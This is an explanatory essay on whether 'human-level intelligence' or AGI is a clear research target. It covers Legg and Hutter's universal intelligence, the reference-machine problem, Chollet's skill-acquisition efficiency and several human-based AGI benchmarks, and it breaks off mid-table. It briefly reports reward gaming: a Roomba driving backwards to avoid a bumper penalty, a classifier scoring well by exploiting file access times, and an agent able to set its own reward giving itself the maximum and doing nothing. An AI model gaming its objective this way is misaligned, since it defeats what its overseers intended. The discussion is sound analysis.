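# Is "human-level intelligence" a clear target, and does it matter for aligning AI with human values?

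## What does it mean to say that AI research lacks a clear target?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the study and construction of machines that do things that take intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. A larger ambition of the field has always been to build a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Such a machine is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with broad abilities at or above the human level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, both describe their work in terms of AGI. The exact criterion is in dispute. In *Science*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) reported that AI researchers argue over what AGI means, "or whether it means anything coherent at all".

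The ambition goes back to the document that gave the field its name. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer working from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be ...".

The 1955 Dartmouth proposal claims that intelligence can be described precisely, but it does not claim to have the description. It lists seven topics, including language, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity, and is open about the state of each. It suggests that much of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules, but says that nobody had formulated this idea precisely or worked out examples. It also suggests that creative thinking may be competent thinking with some randomness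 added, a conjecture it calls "clearly incomplete".

Critics say that seventy years later the description is still missing. Mitchell points out that cognitive science, where one would expect to find it, has no rigorous definition of general intelligence. Researchers have still built AI systems without one. The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for example, learn to predict the next word in a passage of text, and they pick up abilities that no programmer ever described. So the Dartmouth conjecture may have proposed only one way to build intelligent machines. But with a precise description, researchers could also have known when they had finished, and training a model on a great deal of text doesn't give them a way to know that.

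### Three aims under one name

"Replicating human intelligence" can mean copying how people think, matching what people can do, or achieving goals by whatever means work. In most discussions of the field's target, people switch between these meanings.

Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* shows how such aims differ by describing both a person and a computer as having a stream of percepts $P$ (inputs), a sequence of internal states $S$, and a stream of actions $A$ (outputs). A definition of AI then states the respects in which the computer $C$ should resemble the human $H$. Wang's classification has five entries, but a coarser division is enough here.

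Someone who wants to copy how people think needs all three parts to correspond:

$$P_C \approx P_H, \quad S_C \approx S_H, \quad A_C \approx A_H$$

Simulating the brain is the extreme case. A milder version compares steps of reasoning. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early program called the General Problem Solver, wanted more than correct answers from it, so they compared its steps with those of people working on the same problems. The program solved the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. However, as Pennachin and Goertzel observe in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, it did no learning, and its rigidity limited the kinds of problem it could handle.

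Someone who wants AI to match what people can do may ignore how the machine works inside. On this view, the machine only has to produce a comparable solution when given a problem a person can solve.

If the target is to achieve goals by any means, it also no longer involves a comparison with humans. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, later described AI as concerned with methods of achieving goals, and said these methods are similar whether the problem solver is "human, a Martian, or a computer program". Mitchell quotes a widely used definition of general intelligence that doesn't mention humans either: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

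A pocket calculator achieves one goal, correct arithmetic, faster and more reliably than anyone alive, but it does not calculate as a person does and can do almost nothing else that a person can. Pennachin and Goertzel remark that people cannot imitate a pocket calculator without absurdly long delays, and nobody counts this against human intelligence. They use this to argue that a machine should not have to imitate people to count as intelligent. In the Turing test, a program passes if a questioner in a typed conversation cannot tell it from a person. On their view, passing would be enough to show general intelligence, but a machine could have general intelligence and fail.

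Wang compares the situation to flight. "To fly" and "to fly as a bird" are both reasonable goals, but a team that confuses them will reject good aeroplanes for not flying like birds. He also denies that the aims of AI research eventually converge. Even a perfect simulation of a brain would not necessarily produce human behaviour, because behaviour also depends on a body and a history. If he is right, readers can learn little from a report of "progress towards human intelligence" unless they know which aim the progress served.

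### Undefined, vague, contested

The complaint that the target is unclear also covers more than one thing. A target can be undefined, vague or contested.

A target is undefined if there is no criterion for having reached it. In the 1955 Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues called a problem well defined if it is possible "to test mechanically" whether a proposed answer is valid. Unlike checkmate, "as intelligent as a person" does not meet that standard, or did not in 1955. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the same complaint about AGI in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. "The problem is that we don't know what we want," he says, so there is no roadmap to the goal and no reliable way to recognise it.

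A vague target, like "tall", has clear cases on either side but no sharp line between them. A pocket calculator is clearly not an AGI and a machine that could do everything that any person can do clearly would be, but people will disagree about the cases in between. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepted this in a 2024 interview that appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* He said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and expected that he and his interviewer would not agree even on the year. Vagueness is a fairly mild defect, because someone can set a line when a decision requires one, as the law does with the age of adulthood.

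Contested targets are harder to repair because people prefer different criteria, each perhaps quite precise, according to their interests or values. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". That is a natural measure for a company, but it gives no weight to abilities that nobody pays for. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since different abilities can conflict. Young children are poor long-term planners for much the same reasons that they learn quickly and flexibly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how researchers and companies define AGI, argues that such definitions present value-laden choices as if they were technical ones. If so, stipulating a threshold won't resolve the dispute, because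 the parties disagree about what the threshold is for.

The lack of a clear target perhaps shouldn't worry a working scientist much, at least at the outset. Wang grants that research can begin without a clear definition, and that the boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology emerged gradually. But he argues that rival schools in other sciences at least agree on the problems they are studying, whereas AI researchers don't, and so cannot agree on milestones or tests. His argument counts against anyone who announces that the goal is near, but much less against an engineer who wants a better translation program and doesn't care what people call it.

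### How AGI became the name of the target

Early predictions about AI had a broad target. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, was quoted in *Life* magazine in 1970 as promising that within eight years a machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Neither prediction came true, and most researchers turned to narrower tasks, some with great success. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov, one of the greatest human chess players.

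Some researchers thought that the field had lost sight of its goal. Around 2002 two of them, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew this was too provocative because, as he says in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but used it. He later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article on future technologies. Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* came out in late November 2006 but is usually dated 2007, its copyright year.

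Its opening chapter contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area. An AGI would solve complex problems in many domains and control itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Goertzel, who spread the term, concedes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside some very abstract mathematics.

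The companies that later took up the term left out worries, feelings and physical tasks. Mitchell describes how definitions narrowed to "cognitive tasks" because robots turned out to be bad at folding laundry and fixing plumbing. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, speaks of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter requires a system to do most economically valuable work. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an explainer for IBM, require it to match human cognitive abilities "across any task". A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still fall well short of IBM's.

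The term has also come to imply very high ability. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, complains in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence or consciousness. He wants to keep breadth separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. With so many meanings in use, it is less surprising that people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In 2026 OpenAI suggested that it may have arrived or be imminent with its model Astra, and four academics at the University of California San Diego, whose case Johnson reports, hold that it is already here, while other researchers deny it.

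### Alignment, and some words for measurement

Value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions, interests or values. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell introduces the problem by describing an old computer on which she learned to program. It had a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". She could type it after an error, and the machine would try to work out what she had intended. It succeeded surprisingly often. Alignment researchers want something like that from systems that do far more than run a programmer's commands.

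One difficulty is that machines learn from proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for the things people care about. Mitchell tells of a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, so the Roomba started driving backwards.

Until then, the front bumper had been a good indicator of collisions, because a vacuum cleaner that drives forwards and rarely triggers it is rarely hitting anything. That connection broke once the machine had an incentive to avoid triggering the bumper and a way to do so without hitting the furniture any less. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, by which a proxy tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it is optimised.

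Claims about intelligence need measurements. An operational definition specifies which measurement decides whether a term applies. One such definition for AGI is the "coffee test", often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A machine passes if it can walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Anyone who accepts this test has a defined target. Whether it is the right target is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. For example, an engineer might build a robot that passes the coffee test but can do nothing else, and so lacks general intelligence.

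Mitchell describes a real case of low construct validity. A researcher grew suspicious of an image classifier's excellent results and found that it was sorting the images by how long each file took to open. This worked because different classes of image were stored in databases with slightly different access times. The score was accurate, but it measured the speed of the databases, and nobody would have known this from the score alone.

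Critics of the field often conflate the claim that AI research has no clear target when it aims at human-level or general intelligence with the claim that this makes alignment harder to define, test or achieve. A person could accept the first claim and doubt the second. The programmer, for example, knew that he wanted his furniture left alone without having a theory of intelligence. Mitchell, however, argues in Quanta Magazine that without a better understanding of what intelligence is, and how separable it is from the rest of our lives, "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution". She says that defining and solving the alignment problem will require a broad, scientifically based theory of intelligence.

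## Can intelligence be defined without reference to humans?

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, helped write the definition of general intelligence that Mitchell quotes: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reached it by comparing psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and keeping what most of them had in common. They then turned it into an equation that doesn't mention people and gives a score to any agent, whether a person, a fly or a chess computer.

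Legg and Hutter had a practical reason for leaving humans out of their definition. An IQ score gives someone's standing within a group. A group of machines would change with every advance in technology, and some machines may be many orders of magnitude better than others, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale.

### Universal intelligence

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, and an intelligent player will eventually notice and change policy. Legg and Hutter use rewards, as dog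 trainers do, because the learner may not understand an explanation of the goal.

The score of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly its policy: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far;
- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, given the same history;
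- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1;
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment;
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a fixed universal computer, the "reference machine";
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

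A universal computer is one that can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.

The environments cannot all count equally because $E$ is infinite, so Legg and Hutter weight each one by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Simpler environments get more weight, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, which IQ tests already reward. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer earns no credit.

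Some of the resulting rankings seem right. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that records which actions have paid off after which observations scores higher, since almost every environment has some regularity that it can exploit. Legg and Hutter are much less sure that people would score well compared with some machine learning algorithms, because the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. A machine could perhaps match a person's score without having anything like a person's abilities, which matters for anyone who hopes to use $\Upsilon$ as the target for AGI.

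Nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on $K$, the length of the shortest program for each environment. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will ever stop running. So a researcher who finds a program for an environment knows that $K$ is at most that program's length, but in general cannot rule out that it is smaller. The score is also a sum over infinitely many environments.

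Legg and Hutter accept this. They compare their definition to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random either, although statisticians use such checks all the time. On this view, universal intelligence ($\Upsilon$) isn't an operational definition and still needs a test. For a test, they suggest running an agent on a large sample of environments and replacing $K$ with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, a related set of letter puzzles such as continuing the series a, d, g, j, already uses a measure of that kind.

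### Who chooses the reference machine?

The equation has a worse problem than the uncomputable $K$, and it shows up even in an example small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose there are only three environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

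Then

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{0.9}{4} + \tfrac{0.1}{16} + \tfrac{0.1}{64} \approx 0.233, \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{0.2}{4} + \tfrac{0.9}{16} + \tfrac{0.9}{64} \approx 0.120$$

A comes out as nearly twice as intelligent as B, although B does far better in two of the three environments. But complexity is the length of a program, and the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. On a different reference machine, environment 3 might take 2 bits to specify and environment 1 might take 6. Now

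$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{0.9}{64} + \tfrac{0.1}{16} + \tfrac{0.1}{4} \approx 0.045, \qquad \Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{0.2}{64} + \tfrac{0.9}{16} + \tfrac{0.9}{4} \approx 0.284$$

and B is over six times as intelligent as A. Neither agent has changed, and both earn exactly the same rewards as before.

Switching universal computers can substantially change the weights in $\Upsilon$, even though a well-known theorem limits how much it changes complexity. Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first loads a translation program, so switching computers changes every complexity by at most the length of that program. A few extra bits don't matter for a string whose shortest program is a billion bits long. In $\Upsilon$, however, complexity is in an exponent, so a fixed number of extra bits changes a weight by a fixed factor. In the toy example, no complexity changed by more than 4 bits, but the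 switch multiplied one weight by 16 and divided another by 16.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Hutter returned to the question with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), where they describe their results as "entirely negative".

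Their results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had proposed earlier. AIXI starts by assigning a weight to every computable environment, drops those its experience rules out, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward across the rest. No computer could run it, but by construction no agent has a higher universal intelligence, provided AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter write $\xi$ for the weighted mixture of all environments that a choice of machine produces. They also discount later rewards and allow a slightly larger set of environments than the 2007 definition does.

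Their central theorem applies to any policy $\pi$ that a computer could carry out, any mixture $\xi$ and any number $\varepsilon > 0$. For each such choice, there is another mixture $\xi'$ according to which the next action that $\pi$ prescribes is always the only optimal one, provided that the agent has followed $\pi$ so far and that the expected reward from continuing to follow it, according to $\xi$, is above $\varepsilon$.

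In the proof, the prior $\xi'$ gives most of its weight to one environment. This environment behaves like the original mixture as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates. An agent that assigns this environment high probability never deviates while $\pi$ earns a tolerable reward, so it never tests whether deviating would really end the reward. Leike and Hutter call $\xi'$ a dogmatic prior. For instance, if $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, an AIXI that is dogmatic about $\pi$ will also get only a third of the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

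Three corollaries apply this to intelligence scores:

- For any $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ such that the AIXI built on $\xi'$ scores within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible score, as measured by $\xi$.
- For any AIXI built on $\xi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ by which that AIXI scores at most $\varepsilon$, while the highest possible score is at least $1 - \varepsilon$.
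- For any computable policy and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\xi'$ by which that policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible score.

The policy in the last corollary could be to do nothing. If only a fixed number of steps count toward the agent's reward, another of their theorems shows that some mixture makes every policy optimal, and therefore all agents equally intelligent.

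Leike and Hutter prove that no agent is better than another under every choice of weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Hutter had already proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) still cites this in AIXI's favour. But in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, because wherever two policies first choose different actions, some environment rewards the first forever and punishes the second. The toy example is therefore not a special case. If two agents earn different rewards in even one environment, some weights rank the first higher and others rank the second higher.

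Leike and Hutter's theorems show that perverse reference machines exist. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they have no criterion for a natural one. Markus Müller looked for one by asking how easily universal machines imitate each other, but the probability distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. Another option is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, though, and the requirement may not exclude much. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a machine that is dogmatic down to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the original. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the dogma is, and "do nothing" is a simple dogma.

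Several results depend little on the choice of reference machine. Complexity is still independent of the machine up to a constant. A predictor that starts from any of these mixtures makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence, and changing the machine changes that limit only by a constant. Even a dogmatic AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. The problem arises when the system acts, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes and so can keep a bad assumption forever, while a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed. Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores much more and approaches the best possible average reward on any reference machine, but to do so it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

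Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. I think the same goes for $\Upsilon$ as a target.

 The equation is precise, but it ranks agents only after someone has decided which environments are simple.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, deliberately gave up an absolute scale of intelligence. He begins by criticizing how AI researchers measure progress. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a version of the game restricted to 16 of its more than 100 characters.

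Chollet argues that the developers had produced skill by supplying experience. Developers can also produce it by supplying prior knowledge, as when an engineer works out how to solve one kind of IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program. The program then gets the puzzles right, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise.

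In his formal version, a system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which then has to handle new situations without the system's help. Leaving out some averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes

$$\text{value} \times \text{skill} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn well enough and that have some value to whoever is measuring.

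Chollet defines the terms of the fraction by the length of programs, as Legg and Hutter do with complexity. Let $H(S)$ be the length of $S$, the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let $H(S \mid X)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ with the help of $X$. If $I_0$ is the system before training, its priors are the share of the solution that it already contains:

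$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Experience is the share that comes from the training data. It is the sum, over all training steps, of the information that is both relevant to the solution and new to the system. If a system is given a hundred repetitions of a lesson, the last ninety count against a slow learner that needed them all, but not against a fast learner that had absorbed enough after ten.

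Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the initial system and $T$, the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid T, I_0)}{H(S)}$$

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task. The first starts with a tenth of the solution, gets three tenths from training and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, so its fraction is $0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25$. The second has the same training but starts with six tenths of the solution. Because less is missing, its generalisation difficulty is only 0.2, and its fraction is $0.2 / (0.6 + 0.3) \approx 0.22$. Built-in knowledge lowers the score both by raising the denominator and by reducing the generalisation difficulty in the numerator.

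Chollet's idea of intelligence is very different from Legg and Hutter's. An example is a machine that looks up the right answer to everything in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent achieves its results, so by their definition the machine is highly intelligent if the table works in a wide range of environments. By Chollet's definition it has almost no intelligence, because it started with the solutions and had nothing left to learn.

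The two definitions also treat simplicity differently. Chollet imagines a program that has to label points on a line. In training it sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. It is then tested on −0.1, which should be labelled "true". The simplest rule gets this wrong, while a longer program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one gets it right. For Chollet, if the simplest behaviour that succeeds in training keeps working afterwards, the task has no generalisation difficulty and so doesn't test intelligence. Legg and Hutter apply Occam's razor to explanations of the environment, while Chollet applies it to programs for acting in it, so the two views don't contradict each other, but an agent could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

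### Where people come back in

Chollet's fraction does not mention humans, but the reference to humans returns when someone has to set the scope of tasks and the value of each one. Chollet calls the value function a subjective frame of reference and says that a measure of human-like intelligence should give no value to tasks irrelevant to human experience.

His reason is that human intelligence is much less general than it seems to us. He compares it to physical fitness. A fit person tends to be good at running, swimming and sit-ups, but isn't suited to the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the trivial rule of always going to the farthest point next. IQ tests don't reveal this limitation because they contain only tasks that people can do.

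Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Legg and Hutter argue that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't give all environments equal weight. This is a good answer, but it makes the results depend on the weights, and Leike and Hutter showed that the mathematics does little to determine them.

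Chollet's account of fair tests also relies on human knowledge. Since built-in knowledge is hard to quantify, he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge. A system compared with people should therefore start with roughly the knowledge people are born with. He takes his list of that knowledge from the Core Knowledge theory in developmental psychology. It includes the knowledge that objects hold together and persist and that some of them are agents with goals, along with small numbers and elementary geometry. He tried to design his ARC puzzles, the first of the ARC-AGI tests, to assume nothing else. He grants that psychology hasn't settled the exact list, so this part of his target still depends on progress in cognitive science, much as Mitchell says the whole field does.

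Chollet's definition still depends on a reference machine, which he fixes at the start, noting that the choice affects complexity only by a constant. However, his measures of priors and generalisation difficulty are ratios of program lengths, and a constant can change such a ratio a lot if the solution to a task is short. His formula is also uncomputable, and he proposes working with approximations.

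One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is one way of showing intelligence. This seems about right, and Chollet claims no more. He says that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful.

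### Adapting with too little

Pei Wang offered a third definition in 1995, well before the other two. In words that Legg and Hutter quote, he defined intelligence as the ability of an information processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". This definition doesn't refer to humans either, and it has no formula. By this definition, a pocket calculator isn't intelligent because it doesn't adapt and has all the knowledge and time it needs for the sums it does.

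Legg and Hutter object that the mention of limited resources is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real agent has limited resources, the definition needn't say so. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that machines that used it were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

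The rat is a good objection to defining intelligence as results divided by computing power, but Wang's definition names a condition under which an agent has to work, and the rat and the person both meet it. The more powerful computer is a real difficulty for him, since AIXI, with unlimited computing power, would fall outside his definition while having the highest score on Legg and Hutter's. A defender of Wang could accept that, because AIXI never has to decide what to think about next or when to stop, and intelligence arguably consists largely in making such decisions sensibly. Which reply one prefers depends on what one wants the word "intelligence" for. Either way, Wang's definition gives no way to compare two agents that both adapt, so a developer cannot use it to judge how close a system is to the goal.

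### How far a definition without humans can go

A definition can avoid mentioning humans, as all three do, but it is much harder to avoid choosing which tasks count and by how much. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI*, a theoretical preprint, that this holds for any notion of generality. In his account, "this system is an AGI" is an incomplete statement until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. Requiring success at every task would make the definition impossible to meet, since some well-defined problems cannot be solved by any computer. If the tasks are restricted until success is possible, the definition's meaning comes entirely from that restriction.

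The choice of environments needn't refer to people. An engineer could rank underwater robots by weighting environments according to how often they occur on the sea floor. But someone who wants a machine that is useful to people will choose tasks that matter to people, and general ability is a poor substitute for ability at those tasks. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out, nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI. Agents that start out knowing a lot about Earth do better here, even if they do worse in most other computable worlds.

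Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't refer to humans, and it also takes the agent's goals as given. The environment supplies the rewards, and the agent's only task is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter admit that this is artificial, since the universe doesn't reward anybody, and people judge for themselves whether what happens to them is good or bad. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world. They don't want the agent to control this system, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward and do nothing else.

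So reflecting on which goals are worth having raises an agent's $\Upsilon$ only if it brings in more reward. $E$ includes environments that reward an agent for curing a disease and others that reward it for spreading the disease, and skill at either counts towards the score. Many arguments about the risks of AI use "intelligence" in this goal-neutral sense.

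## What does "human-level" mean, and which humans set the level?

Definitions of human-level AI take both the tasks and the standard from people. This makes them look easier to apply than definitions that leave people out, but people differ and spend their time on different things. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions. The conditions matter because, for example, a person with a calculator and plenty of time is much better at arithmetic than the same person with neither.

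### Paid work

The standard in OpenAI's charter is outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. People can apply it without a theory of intelligence, since employers already judge whether someone does a job well enough. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, and note that it emphasises measurable performance.

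How to measure "most" is less obvious. In a hypothetical economy with 100 hours of work a week, carers work 50 hours at \$10 an hour, drivers 30 hours at \$15 and programmers 20 hours at \$50. A machine that outperforms only the programmers can do one of the three jobs, which takes up a fifth of the hours. But programming accounts for \$1,000 of the \$1,950 in wages, or 51%, so the machine can do most of the work by value. If competition from the machine then pushed the price of programming down to \$5 an hour, programming would be worth \$100 out of \$1,050, less than 10%, and the machine would no longer qualify, even though its abilities hadn't changed. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing prices at some date, but its definition doesn't specify one.

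The definition also doesn't specify which humans the machine has to outperform. The obvious candidates are the people who do each job for a living. That would be a very high standard, because the machine would have to beat programmers at programming, surgeons at surgery and so on through most of the economy, which no individual could come close to doing.

### Percentiles

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed Levels of AGI, a scale with several steps instead of a single threshold. They rate a system on how well it performs, as a percentile of skilled adults, and on how broad its abilities are. A chess program that beats every human player gets the top performance rating but is still narrow. According to Aguilera Briones, they put the leading language models on the first step of the general scale, "Emerging AGI". They said no public system had reached "Competent AGI", the step closest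 to what most people had meant by the term.

A percentile means little unless we know which group it refers to. A machine that reads as well as the median literate adult is unremarkable, but one that matches the median translator of Finnish contracts into Japanese does that task better than almost everyone alive. So a scale that compares machines with skilled adults is much more demanding for tasks that few people can do.

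In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) instead propose comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. They want a broad sample, but they require this schooling because they also want to know how systems will cope with real situations, which often call for knowledge people get from school. The people and the AI system would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same access to tools.

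The tasks would cover ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these. A system would get a percentile for each faculty but no overall score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at anything tested.

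Being above the median in everything is much rarer than being above the median. If the ten faculties were unrelated, the share of people above the median in all of them would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

If the same people were in the top half for every faculty, the share would be 50%. Scores on mental tests tend to correlate, so the true figure is somewhere in between, but a system that passes this test is not equivalent to an average person. For the 99th percentile, the share can't be more than 1% and could easily be zero, in which case nobody in the sample would meet the standard derived from it.

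Nobody can apply the whole framework yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems and say tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps. When Google announced the framework, it opened a public competition to design some of the missing tests.

### A well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition based on people. It requires an AI to equal or surpass the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition leaves out economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions. A profit target like the \$100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered would therefore not show that a system was general. The definition also leaves out physical skills, because it is meant to measure the mind and not its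 "actuators or sensors".

To decide which abilities make up that versatility, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The model comes from more than a century of factor analysis, in which psychologists give many tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who can repeat long strings of digits are usually good at repeating sentences too, but only slightly better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, then the first two tests probably measure one ability and the third measures another. The model arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and many narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals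 now follow it, at least implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and give each 10% of the total score. They divide each domain's points among narrower abilities and describe tasks for each ability. Anyone can give a system the tasks and judge its answers. The table shows an example from each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), as percentages of the points available in that domain.

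| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 40 | 100 |
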